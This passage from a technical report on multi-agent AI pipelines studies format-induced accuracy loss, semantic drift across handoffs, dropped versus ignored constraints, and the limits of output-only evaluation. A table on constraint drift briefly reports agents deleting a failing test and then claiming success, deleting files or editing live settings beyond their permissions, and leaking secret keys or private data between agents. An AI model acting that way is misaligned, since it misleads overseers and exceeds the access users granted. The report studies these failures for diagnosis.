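Format requirements reduce accuracy in some models, mostly because of the request in the prompt. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers either in free form or in one of four formats. All six open-weight models, whose parameters are public, were less accurate on average with a format. Requesting the format lowered their accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it through constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6.

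Three of the four commercial models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only requested a format. But when constrained decoding forced one of them, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, to write mathematical answers in XML, its accuracy fell by about 59 points and it filled answer fields with placeholder sentences. It lost no accuracy in JSON. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which concerns small models, calls this kind of result "wrong answer, valid schema".

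*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found much larger losses on 100 difficult mathematics problems. Fan also asked for the same detailed explanation in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions' length.

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
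| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's loss came largely from answers that hit the length limit, so a larger limit might remove much of it. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as large. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, also dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, but that is only seven answers out of 133.

Lee and colleagues found Haiku 4.5 and two other models largely unaffected. The results probably conflict because the tasks and forms differed. Fan used only the hardest problems and a long schema that asked for the known values, the approach, verified steps and more, whereas Lee's form for mathematics had two fields, reasoning and answer. A team therefore has to test its own form rather than rely on a model's reputation for handling JSON.

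The newest of these experiments supports the view that the constraint itself does little harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with the same prompt and format, and constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. The most consistent gains came from constraints that excluded impossible answers, such as requiring exactly four letters when the task was to join the last letters of four names. Reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning freely, even though the JSON had a field for reasoning.

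Results from 2025 also depend on how much room the format leaves for reasoning. Lee and colleagues cite Raspanti and colleagues, who found that constraints improved the translation of text into logic by preventing malformed output. Fan cites Banerjee and colleagues, who preserved reasoning by adding grammar rules that allowed it. All these experiments test single answers, not what survives a series of handoffs between agents.

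### When the interface causes the reasoning error

A required format can keep an agent from working out its answer before giving it. Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply only through a function call, the structured request a model uses to operate a tool. The model generally filled in the arguments without any visible reasoning, and its accuracy was 10%, compared with 60% when it reasoned freely.

The ordering agent could fail in the same way if it had to reply immediately with a carrier and a price. Its context would contain the full tax condition, so comparing 850 with 900 would correctly count as a reasoning error under the five questions. But the reply format would have caused that error, so the team might be able to fix it without changing the model.

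The usual repair is to let the model reason first and format the result afterwards. When Lee and colleagues used a separate call for formatting, results improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened significantly in 2, while token use roughly doubled. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method in which the model reasons freely until a trigger switches on the format constraint. This produced valid output every time and added only 5 to 20 tokens. A team can test whether a format is causing errors in a particular case by giving the model the same context several times, with and without the chance to reason first, and comparing how often it answers correctly.

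## Measuring semantic drift and lost constraints

In a chain of agents, content can also disappear a little at a time, because each agent rewords the message it received and the next agent works from the new version. This gradual change of meaning is called semantic drift. To measure it, an investigator starts with a source whose facts and conditions are already listed, then compares every later message with that list.

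### Scoring each message item by item

The investigator passes the source through the chain and examines the message after each hop, which is one rewrite by an agent. The investigator marks each item on the list as kept, altered or dropped, and marks any statement the source does not support as invented. Three hops in the transport example might go as follows.

| Item in the source | After hop 1 | After hop 2 | After hop 3 |
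|---|---|---|---|
| 12 sensors | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 1.5 kg each | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Below 8 °C | Kept | Altered: "keep cool" | Altered: "keep cool" |
| At most 900 euros | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Including 20% tax | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Not in the source | | | Invented: "deliver by Friday" |

Two ratios summarise the result. Recall is the share of the source's items that the message keeps, and precision is the share of the message's own statements that are correct:

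recall = kept / (kept + altered + dropped)

precision = kept / (kept + altered + invented)

After the third hop, recall is 2/5, or 40%, and precision is 2/4, or 50%. A message containing only "12 sensors, at most 900 euros" would have 100% precision but still 40% recall. Precision therefore cannot detect a condition that is missing entirely.

Reporting conditions separately from other facts also helps. A chain that keeps 19 of 20 items looks reliable even if it always loses the tax condition, which puts every order at risk.

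Two common methods check whether a message still contains an item. A program can search the message for the item's exact wording, or a model can read only the message and answer a question about the item, such as "What is the highest permitted temperature?". Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, scored the same messages both ways. When a strong model wrote messages as lines of keys and values, the questions found 8.3 percentage points more facts than the search, because the model had reworded facts without changing them. When a weak model wrote the messages, the search found 3 to 5 points more than the questions in three of five formats. Zeng attributes this to the message keeping the names and numbers but losing the relations between them. For example, a search for "900 euros" would succeed even if the message now gave that sum as the value of the cargo.

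### Why high similarity can hide a lost constraint

A quicker method compares whole texts. Software turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The simplest vector records which words a text contains, and it is enough to show the problem. Suppose the source is "Ship 12 sensors below 8 °C for at most 900 euros including 20% tax", and we compare it with two messages.

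| Message | Similarity to the source | Conditions kept |
|---|---|---|
| "Ship 12 sensors, keep cool, for at most 900 euros including 20% tax" | 0.82 | The temperature limit is gone |
| "Ship a dozen sensors under 8 °C and pay no more than 900 euros with 20% tax included" | 0.50 | All |

The defective message shares 11 words with the source and the complete one shares 8, so any word-overlap threshold that accepts the complete message also accepts the defective one, which would allow a vehicle at 12 °C.

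Modern systems use embeddings, vectors that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Embeddings would probably match "a dozen" with "12" and might rank these two messages correctly. But they still reduce the whole text to one comparison, and a temperature limit is a small part of a message about shipping sensors.

A model acting as judge can miss a lost constraint if it checks only whether the source supports each statement in the message. If the source requires cargo to be kept below 8 °C and the message contains only "keep cool", the message passes, because cargo below 8 °C is cool. The judge also has to check whether the message still implies "below 8 °C".

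Scores for support and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual prompts in sequence, each seeing the original prompt and the earlier answers. They combined embedding similarity with a model judge to score how far each answer lacked factual support. In chains of three agents, this hallucination score improved from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Every agent in these chains kept the original prompt, a protection that many handoffs lack.

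### From one hop to several

If each handoff keeps an item with probability p, independently of what happened before, then the item survives n handoffs with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and five handoffs, this is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, so a 5% loss rate per handoff removes almost a quarter of the items on average.

Independence often fails because some items are harder to keep than others. Suppose that agents always keep 90% of the items and keep each of the rest with probability 0.5 at each hop. The first hop keeps 95% of the items on average. After five hops, the average is 90%, compared with the 77% that the formula gives, but only 3% of the difficult items remain, and the difficult items may well be the conditions.

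Conditions can also be lost together. If three conditions each have a 0.77 probability of surviving five hops, independently of one another, the probability that all three survive is 0.46. If they are in one sentence that agents either keep or cut as a whole, that probability is 0.77. The formula also doesn't account for a later agent restoring a lost item after seeing the original request.

An investigator should therefore measure every hop instead of measuring one and extrapolating.

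### The telephone experiments

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line and compare the last version with the first. Perez and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models, tracking properties such as toxicity and length as texts were repeatedly rewritten, but they did not check factual accuracy. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) checked it as models translated English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. The study used 150 documents from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news) and mainly two models, with seven and eight billion parameters.

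One news item was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the version produced after ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation. The figure 50,000 appears in every version that Mohamed and colleagues print, although its meaning changed twice.

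The study measured factuality with FActScore, which splits a text into single claims and has a judge model check each against a reference, here the original document. Chains through French, German or Dutch lost much less than chains through Thai. When two models shared the work on a route through both French and Thai, the score also fell steeply, to 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds. FActScore measures precision, so recall could have been even lower if the texts also omitted claims from the original.

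These results do not transfer directly to handoffs, because ten rounds on that route involve 30 translations and the models were small and far less capable than current ones. The results also depended on how randomly the model chose its words. In a smaller test with 30 news articles and French, with almost no randomness, factuality dipped in the first two rounds and then stayed stable.

### Relaying twelve known facts

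Zeng's experiment is closer to a handoff between agents. A program generated briefs about software migrations, incidents and logistics, each with twelve facts, such as a task's owner, a deadline or a prohibition. Six agents passed on each brief in turn, and each saw only the previous message. Zeng compared five message formats: free prose; prose written under an instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly; JSON with six fixed fields; "subject, predicate, object" lines; and key-value lines.

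In chains of DeepSeek-v4-flash, the strong model, the grader could still answer at least 97.3% of the questions after six hops in every format. Adding a small analysis task at each hop made the messages 24% to 53% longer but changed recall by less than two percentage points.

The weak model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, lost much more. The table gives the share of facts that a search still found in their original wording.

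| Format, weak model | After hop 1 | After hop 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with the instruction to be exact | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| JSON with fixed fields | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Subject, predicate, object | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Keys and values | 72.5% | 59.3% |

The simple formula gives far too low an estimate for JSON. If every hop had kept 84.2% of the facts independently, only 36% would have survived six hops, but 80% did. The weak model lost facts when it first converted the prose into JSON, but it copied the JSON fairly reliably after that. Zeng suggests that a fixed field gives each fact a stable place. Structure alone is not enough to prevent further losses, since the other two structured formats kept losing facts.

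A team with a weak agent in its chain should therefore test the format with that agent. Comparing only one strong model and one weak model can't show how the effect depends on ability, especially since the two also differed in family and in the software that ran them. The strong model was also the grader, but the search, which needs no grader, gave a similar ranking.

### How much the instructions matter

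Zeng's near-perfect result applies to strong models, each told to pass on the complete brief. Many real agents have to select, shorten or act on what they receive, and Zeng cites a study of delegation in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages.

Instructions also affect how much information is preserved. In another test by Mohamed and colleagues, with 30 articles, a prompt that forbade adding, omitting or changing details kept more facts than a plain request to translate. With Zeng's strong model, the instruction to be exact gave perfect recall after six hops, and the messages were 26% shorter than the JSON versions.

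*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) raises a more basic objection to telephone experiments as models of human society. It examines 576 simulations in which language models stand in for people, and reports that 50.6% of the prompts contained constraints that predetermined the outcome. It also criticizes telling agents only to paraphrase a message, because people fit a story into what they already believe before they retell it. When the researchers reproduced five experiments under stricter rules, which required neutral prompts and agents with lasting memories, many of the reported effects, including the decay of messages in the telephone game, vanished or reversed.

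An engineer has a different aim and may instruct agents to preserve everything. The objection still affects how to interpret a fidelity score, because the score depends on the instructions as well as the model. A team that changes a chain's prompt has to measure the chain again.

### What later agents cannot restore

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on repair. Let X be the source, Y a message about it, and Z whatever a later agent writes using only Y. Then

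I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that a later agent working only from a message cannot have more information about the source than the message contains.

Suppose half of all users mean their price limit to include tax and half do not. The tax basis is then one bit of information. If the sourcing agent writes "limit 900 euros" in both cases, its message carries no information about the tax basis, and neither does anything that later agents derive from it. The ordering agent may still write "including tax" and be right half the time, but it would have written the same for a user who meant the opposite. An investigator can expose these lucky guesses by running the chain repeatedly with two sources that differ only in the tax basis. If the final messages do not differ between the two,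 the chain is not transmitting the condition.

The limit no longer holds if the later agent has new access to the source or relevant knowledge from elsewhere. For example, the agent might read the original request, ask the user, or look up how this customer usually states prices. If W is that additional knowledge, the bound becomes I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y, W).

To test whether later agents would repair an error, Zeng replaced the name of a task's owner with a wrong one after the third hop. Nothing else in the brief implied the right name, so the later agents had no way to correct it. The wrong name survived to the sixth hop in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and the other eleven facts showed no detectable damage. The result does not cover errors an agent could discover, such as a total that contradicts its parts.

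Agents may also fail to check with the source even when they can. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which lists semantic drift in sequential handoffs among 15 risks, tested this with ambiguous requests for travel and share trading. GPT-4o asked for clarification when it handled a request alone, but never did as the first agent in a pipeline, in four scenarios with three runs each. In one case it picked one of several places called Springfield without checking with the user. Later agents received a definite place name and no sign that the user had not chosen it. The count excludes agents whose context gave no reason to ask. The runs were few and GPT-4o is an old model, so the test shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens now.

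### Handing over rules that an agent had to work out

In Zeng's relay, the first agent received every fact in writing. Agents also hand over what they have learned from experience, and these handoffs lose more. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each game had a designer's note that gave its rules in at most 300 characters. The model Liu used to check the games won 95.8% of its attempts with the note and 0.6% without it.

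Liu compared one agent that made eight attempts and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that made one attempt each. Every agent in the chain passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain, and for four of them, the eighth agent scored about as well as the single agent had on its fourth attempt.

Two further conditions show where the loss comes from. The scores below, from 0 to 5, are for gpt-6.1-sol on the ten games where it lost the most.

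| What the agent had to work with | Average score |
|---|---|
| Its own history of all earlier attempts | 4.24 |
| A complete record of other agents' attempts | 4.29 |
| A 300-character note whose writer had seen the complete record | 3.47 |
| A 300-character note whose writer had seen the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |

The difference between the first and last rows is 2.59. Replacing the agent caused no loss when the new agent had the full record. Compressing the record once caused a loss of 0.82, and writing each note from the previous note caused a further loss of 1.82, or 70% of the total. Because Liu selected the ten games for their large losses, the figures for all 56 games are a fairer guide to the overall effect. Across all 56, the total loss was 0.64, and letting the writer see the full record recovered 0.39 of it.

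To track single facts, a reader model marked each rule in a note as right, wrong or absent. A rule that was right in one note was right in the next 89% of the time, but an absent rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The chain preserved conclusions well and rarely reached new ones. Some rules can only be found by comparing several attempts. An agent that has seen only one attempt cannot identify which observations will matter later, so it leaves them out, and no later agent can combine them.

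Instructions helped little here, though they had helped in the relay of known facts. On the ten difficult games, the score was 1.65 with the plain request, 1.98 when writers were told to revise the previous note, and 1.57 when they were asked for a ledger of confirmed, excluded and open points. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for raw observations.

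Under the five questions for classifying an error, the writer of such a note left out the observations from which a later agent might have worked out the rule. It did not omit the rule itself, because it never had it. The sensible repair is to design the system to keep the complete record and give it to whoever writes the next summary. Liu's games are artificial, so the size of the benefit in ordinary work is unknown.

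### Separating dropped from ignored constraints

When an order breaks one of the user's constraints, the investigator looks for that constraint in the context of the agent that acted. The constraint was dropped if it is missing from that context or weaker than the user stated it, and ignored if it arrived intact.

Dropped constraints are counted as a share of all runs, and ignored constraints as a share of the runs in which the agent received them. Suppose that 100 runs have a tax condition, which reaches the ordering agent in 77 of them. The agent breaks the condition in 20 of the 23 runs where it is missing and in 5 of the 77 where it is present. The chain drops the constraint in 23% of runs, and the agent ignores it in 5/77, or 6.5%. Three of the drops would not appear in a list of failed orders, because those orders met the condition anyway. If every message included the condition and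 the agent kept ignoring it at the same rate, failures would fall from 25 to about 6 or 7.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, use a broader concept, constraint drift, which they define as the loss of a safety constraint's practical force while a system works. A constraint has that force if it is available when an agent acts, is tied to the agent's permissions, can be checked against the action's effects, and leaves enough evidence to reconstruct the decision. They distinguish five overlapping modes of drift, with examples from programming. The right-hand column adds this report's classification of each example.

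| Mode | Example | Dropped or ignored? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory drift | A ban on deleting files outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files" | Dropped |
| Authority drift | Permission to read turns into permission to edit live settings | Dropped if the delegated task omits the limit, otherwise ignored |
| Information-flow drift | A secret access key enters a message between agents | Ignored if the sender's context contained the rule against disclosure |
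| Accountability drift | A log records a deletion without evidence that it was authorised | Neither, because the evidence is missing |
| Utility-induced drift | An agent deletes a failing test and then reports success | Ignored if the agent had the rule against deleting tests |

The concept is useful for deciding where to look, but it groups together losses in messages, disobedience and poor records, which need different repairs. Li and colleagues propose keeping constraints as signed records that software checks before an agent acts.

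They tried part of this proposal on AgentLeak, a collection of recorded runs for studying privacy leaks. They applied a disclosure policy to the text of 4,979 runs from healthcare, finance, law and business. One filter checked only the final output, and the other also checked messages between agents and entries in shared memory.

| Share of runs with a leak | No filter | Output filter | Filter on all three channels |
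|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% | 46.7% | 2.7% |
| Any of the three | 68.9% | 68.8% | 5.7% |

The output filter barely changed the overall rate, because almost every run with a leak also had one in an internal message. However, in the replay Li and colleagues edited old recordings, so the agents never had to continue with the censored messages. In a further test, the strictest policy removed every forbidden item from the final output, but also every permitted item. If applied to messages, such a policy would prevent leaks but cause interface errors. A policy that distinguished between fields kept all the permitted content and let through 1.7% of the forbidden content.

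The replay also cannot show how many leaks came from dropped constraints, because a message that leaks a diagnosis does not reveal whether the sending agent's context contained the rule against disclosing it. Determining this would require the agents' contexts as well as their messages.

### When agents receive everything and still fail

Even complete messages do not guarantee a correct result, because the receiver still has to combine them. In *SILO-BENCH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by dividing the data for 30 computing tasks among teams of 2 to 100 agents. To find the largest number overall, for example, the agents had to exchange information. Each task had an exact answer, and a run succeeded only if every agent submitted it. The best of three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9%.

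Zhang and colleagues used rules and two human annotators to sort runs into overlapping kinds of failure.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of classified runs |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 153 | 50.8% |
| An agent submitted before it had enough information | 112 | 37.2% |
| Agents submitted different answers | 90 | 29.9% |
| The log confirmed receipt of all the data, but the answer was wrong | 86 | 28.6% |

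The last row directly tests whether agents combine what they receive. The shares imply 301 classified runs, of which 148 failed, so this kind of error occurred in 58% of the failures. In one case, an agent had everything it needed but submitted 619 instead of 620. These are reasoning errors that better messages would not have prevented.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents are good at communicating and poor at combining what they learn. The table supports the claim about combining better than the claim about communicating, since submitting too early was more common. One agent answered 208 instead of 114 after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. Its context lacked the information needed to answer, but if it could tell that most of the data was missing and could still ask for it, submitting was also a reasoning error.

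Some tasks would have failed even with all the data in one place. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues gave a single agent the complete input. On the hardest tasks, at the size meant for two agents, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded in 80% of runs alone and 41% as a pair. At the size meant for 50 agents, it succeeded in 26.7% of runs alone and never as a team. Dividing the work caused many of the failures, but at the larger size the model failed most runs even without any handoff. All three models tested are older than those in Liu's study, so current models may do better. The comparison is still useful because it shows how many failures would remain if every message were perfect.

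## Why the final output does not show where the error began

Many evaluators never see the messages that agents exchange. These output-only evaluators, which may be people, programs or models, judge a run from its final result, for instance by checking an order against the user's request. In the transport example, such an evaluator can see that the order breaks the price limit. But the order is the same in version A, an interface error in which the ordering agent never received the words "including tax", and in version B, a reasoning error in which it ignored them. Any rule that the evaluator applies to the order must therefore give the same verdict for both versions, so a verdict that names either type of error will be wrong for one of them.

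### Different causes, identical data

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A cause is identifiable if every other possible cause would produce a different pattern of data. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the concept to tests of a model's alignment, explains that when several hypotheses predict identical data, even an infinite amount cannot distinguish between them. A thousand orders for 1,020 euros are therefore no more useful than one for telling version A from version B.

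Other kinds of data can distinguish between processes that produce the same output. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (2026) examines seven artificial decision rules for a reasoning test, one of which solves the problems properly while others take shortcuts. All seven looked the same to an evaluator who saw only the answers to the original problems. Adding four more kinds of observation, one at a time, separated the rules into two, three, five and finally seven groups.

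Real systems have the same problem. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, describes a model that issued a correct command to scroll down by five clicks. The harness scrolled up by 600 clicks instead, because it reversed the direction and treated a distance in pixels as a number of clicks. Another harness carried out the first of several tool calls and silently dropped the rest. Someone who watched only the screen would probably blame the model in both cases. The researchers found the faults by comparing the model's responses with the actions that the harness executed. After they corrected the harness, the scrolling test went from failing all six repetitions to passing all six.

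### The observation-aliasing theorem

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an exact condition for when missing information makes it impossible to guarantee a correct decision. It is a single-author preprint from a company, Tote AI, but the proof of its central theorem is short enough to check by hand.

Suppose the world can be in any of several states. For each state x, let C(x) be the set of actions that are valid in that state, and let Ω(x) be what the decision-maker observes. A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the observation alone. The theorem states that a policy which always chooses a valid action exists if and only if, for every observation y,

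⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all states x with Ω(x) = y

This means that all the states that look alike must have at least one valid action in common.

To prove it, suppose such a policy exists. It chooses one action for the observation y, and this action must be valid in every state that produces y, so it belongs to the intersection. Conversely, if every intersection contains an action, a policy that picks one from each always chooses a valid action. The idea is old, and Heng cites work on reinforcement learning and distributed computing that uses similar arguments.

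Heng's theorem is about agents that choose actions, and its application to an evaluator is this report's own. Here, a state is a complete run with all its messages, the observation is the final output, and the actions are the repairs the evaluator can recommend. Version A needs a repaired message and version B needs repaired reasoning, but both produce the same output, so an evaluator that sees only the output cannot recommend the right repair for both.

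This limit applies only if the evaluator has to choose between the two repairs. Cancelling the order is valid in both versions, and so is replying that the cause is undetermined. A team could also stop the order in both versions by adding a program that calculates the price with tax from the user's original request before any booking. An evaluator who sees only the output can therefore detect a bad result and sometimes block it, but can't tell which component to fix.

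Asking several evaluators does not help if all of them see only the order. Heng shows that when agents compute their messages only from what they have already observed, those observations determine their whole discussion. Three judge models could debate the order at length and agree on the wrong cause. If one of them had read the ordering agent's context and shared what it learned, the panel would have new information and could reach the right answer.

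If k states look the same to an evaluator and each needs a different action, its probabilities of choosing correctly in each state add up to at most 1, even if it guesses. In at least one state, the probability is therefore at most 1/k. For example, the tax condition may have been lost in wording, encoding, transport, parsing or truncation, or the model may have ignored it during inference. If these six cases look the same and each needs a different repair, the evaluator can guarantee only a 1/6 chance of choosing the right one.

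One yes-or-no observation can raise this guarantee to 1/3 if it splits the six possibilities into two groups of three. For example, checking whether the condition was still in the raw message when it reached the receiver's harness separates the first three stages from the last three. Three well-chosen observations are enough to identify the stage.

### An experiment with one hidden event

In the first of ten studies in the preprint, Heng gave the model gpt-6-sol 40 logs of changes to a shared setting. Each log listed 60 events in which three teams committed, reverted or re-applied a change, and the model had to name the version in force at the end. The last event could take three forms, each leaving a different version in force. Heng tested the model on each log twice, once with the last event visible and once with it blacked out. With the event blacked out, the prompt was the same whichever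 event had occurred, so guessing would give about 13 correct answers out of 40.

| What the model could use | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that could not reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
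| A tool that could read the event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence naming the version in force | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

None of the scores between 12 and 17 was significantly above chance. Because Heng built the tasks so that the prompt contained no clue to the hidden event, the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. It does show that the model could do the task, since a single sentence was enough to make every answer correct.

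A second experiment, on 80 new logs, tested models with and without the fact that determined the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 both solved all 80 when the prompt stated which version was in force. Without that statement, Opus solved between 13 and 21, depending on the set-up, and Haiku between 0 and 6, while random guessing would solve about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku assumed that the hidden event had changed nothing. A judge model that cannot see the messages could likewise make the same error consistently, for instance by always blaming the agent that wrote the final output.

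### How much one fact changes the probability

An evaluator can still estimate which cause is more likely. Suppose a team knows from earlier investigations that 30% of its failures begin with an interface error and 70% with a reasoning error. Bayes' rule shows how new evidence e should change this estimate, where I stands for an interface error and R for a reasoning error:

P(I | e) = P(e | I) × 0.3 / [P(e | I) × 0.3 + P(e | R) × 0.7]

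If an interface error and a reasoning error are equally likely to produce the order for 1,020 euros, P(e | I) and P(e | R) are equal and cancel out in Bayes' rule. The probability of an interface error therefore stays at 30% after the evaluator looks at the order.

Suppose the evaluator also reads the message that the ordering agent received. In this hypothetical example, the message lacks the tax condition in 95% of interface cases. In the other 5%, something else was damaged, such as the tax basis of the offer. The message also lacks the condition in 2% of reasoning cases, because the agent got the condition from its standing instructions instead.

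| Evidence | Calculation | Probability of an interface error |
|---|---|---|
| The order alone | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) | 30% |
| The condition is missing from the message | 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.014) | 95% |
| The condition is in the message | 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.686) | 2% |

Without the message, the evaluator can rely only on the initial estimate of 30%. That estimate matters much less once the evaluator has read the message. If the true share of interface errors were 10%, finding the condition missing from the message would still raise the probability of an interface error to 84%.

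Reasoning errors caused 70% of this team's failures, so an evaluator that always answers "reasoning error" would score 70% without examining any of them. The same score from an automatic diagnosis tool would therefore not show that it can diagnose failures, unless it also recognises the interface errors.

### Clues in the output

The final output can show which information had no effect on the result without showing where that information was lost. If an order is priced as if tax did not exist, the error is more likely to involve the tax condition than a wrong carrier or a misread date. But an agent that never received the condition and an agent that ignored it would both price the order that way.

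A clue helps to the extent that one cause produces it more often than the other. If the confirmation contains "total 850 euros, within the limit" in 80% of interface cases and 40% of reasoning cases, finding that phrase raises the probability of an interface error from 30% to 46%. Some clues are much stronger. If the confirmation includes the condition that the limit of 900 euros includes 20% tax, the agent almost certainly received it, which points to a reasoning error. If the agent rejects every offer because the limit is "1.02 euros", a parser has probably misread the German-style figure "1.020", since a model is unlikely to reach such a limit by reasoning.

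Other features of an output are noticeable but reveal little about the cause. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that confident statements of success systematically mislead judge models, whatever the outcome. An agent's explanation of its own failure is also part of the output, and the agent may have written it from the same incomplete context that caused the failure.

Developers can add clues deliberately. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes a method that gives each agent a secret key and uses it to leave a statistical pattern in the agent's choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys can later tell which agent wrote which part of a text, even if the logs are gone, which is useful when nobody knows which agents took part. In the transport example, though, the auditor would find that the ordering agent wrote the order in both versions.

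### Patterns across many runs

A weak clue can become strong evidence if it appears in many runs. Suppose a feature of the output is 1.2 times as likely under an interface error as under a reasoning error. Finding it in one run raises the probability of an interface error from 30% to 34%. Finding it in 20 independent runs that all have the same cause multiplies the odds by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, and raises the probability to 94%. If the feature is equally likely under both causes, finding it in more runs does not change the odds.

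This calculation requires the runs to share one cause, which a team usually can't confirm from outputs alone. *SynAct* (2026) describes a method for finding the decisions that separate successful runs from failed ones, but warns that its score measures only association. A hidden variable can give a decision a high score even if the decision didn't cause the outcome. The method can also mix incomparable cases if it treats different situations as the same.

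Suppose a team finds that orders break the tax condition mostly in runs with long messages. The messages may have been truncated, or the model may be worse at using a condition in a long text. To find out which explanation fits, the team could read the ordering agent's context in a few of those runs.

More runs also cannot supply a fact that the records leave out. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied tests of how agents recover from a failure, for example by retrying or handing the task to another agent. Some of these tests record only which action did best. They prove that such records cannot distinguish two actions with success rates of 90% and 80% from two with rates of 20% and 10%.

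With one trial per action, the first action wins alone with probability 0.18 in both cases (0.9 × 0.2 in one, 0.2 × 0.9 in the other), and the second with probability 0.08 (0.1 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.1). Otherwise they tie. The records have the same distribution for any number of trials, because swapping successes with failures, and the two actions with each other, leaves the difference between their scores unchanged.

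For the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the same actions ranked best in two separate sets of trials in 85.4% of comparisons, but those actions succeeded in only 1.4% of further trials. Every match had occurred because all the actions had failed. The researchers could have caught the problem immediately by calculating the average success rate from data they already had.

Success rates also do not show where an error began. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares combinations of models and harnesses on six benchmarks and finds that combinations with similar scores can run in different ways. Some runs finished properly without solving the task, while others ended abnormally and still earned credit.

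### When one complete trajectory is not enough

A trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions in one run, contains far more information than the output, but it may still not show what caused a failure. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *DiagEval* for agents that test software. Such an agent operates a web application through its buttons and menus and reports whether a function works. When it reports a failure, either the application is defective or the agent made a mistake.

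Hong and colleagues describe the application as a graph of interface states connected by actions. A function works if at least one path leads to the desired state. A successful run proves that such a path exists, but a failed run rules out only the path the agent took, a problem they call the single-trajectory identifiability gap. If a button does not change after a click, the button may be broken, the agent may have clicked beside it, or the change may have appeared in a part of the page the agent could not see.

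Running the same test again often repeats the same mistake. In one example, an agent had to vote for a post in a discussion forum and failed twice, taking almost the same route through the homepage each time. DiagEval uses a language model to examine the failed trajectory and suggest what to try next. It may choose another route to the same goal, look for hidden parts of the page, or repeat an action to see whether the failure recurs. In the forum example, it judged that the agent had not seen enough of the page, and the new attempt raised the vote count from 1,500 to 1,501.

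Hong and colleagues tested DiagEval on two benchmarks. When the application worked but the agent had reported a failure, two plain reruns corrected 28.1% of the reports on one benchmark and 46.2% on the other, while two rounds of DiagEval corrected 59.6% and 62.1%. DiagEval also overturned 26 of 186 correct failure reports on the first benchmark and 11 of 73 on the second. It keeps a running score of whether the application or the agent is at fault, but the researchers set its parameters by hand and warn against treating the score as a calibrated probability.

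The argument applies only partly to messages between agents. If the trace contains the ordering agent's whole context, one run is enough to show that the tax condition was missing. But finding out whether the agent would have obeyed the condition takes a rerun with a corrected message.

### What outcome scores miss

A correct output can also hide errors. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined three models on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules. In the most common type of failure, the agent completed the task but violated the procedure. Scores can also be too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, concluded from logs of the airline part of the same test that the usual set-up had understated by nearly 50% how consistently agents could succeed.

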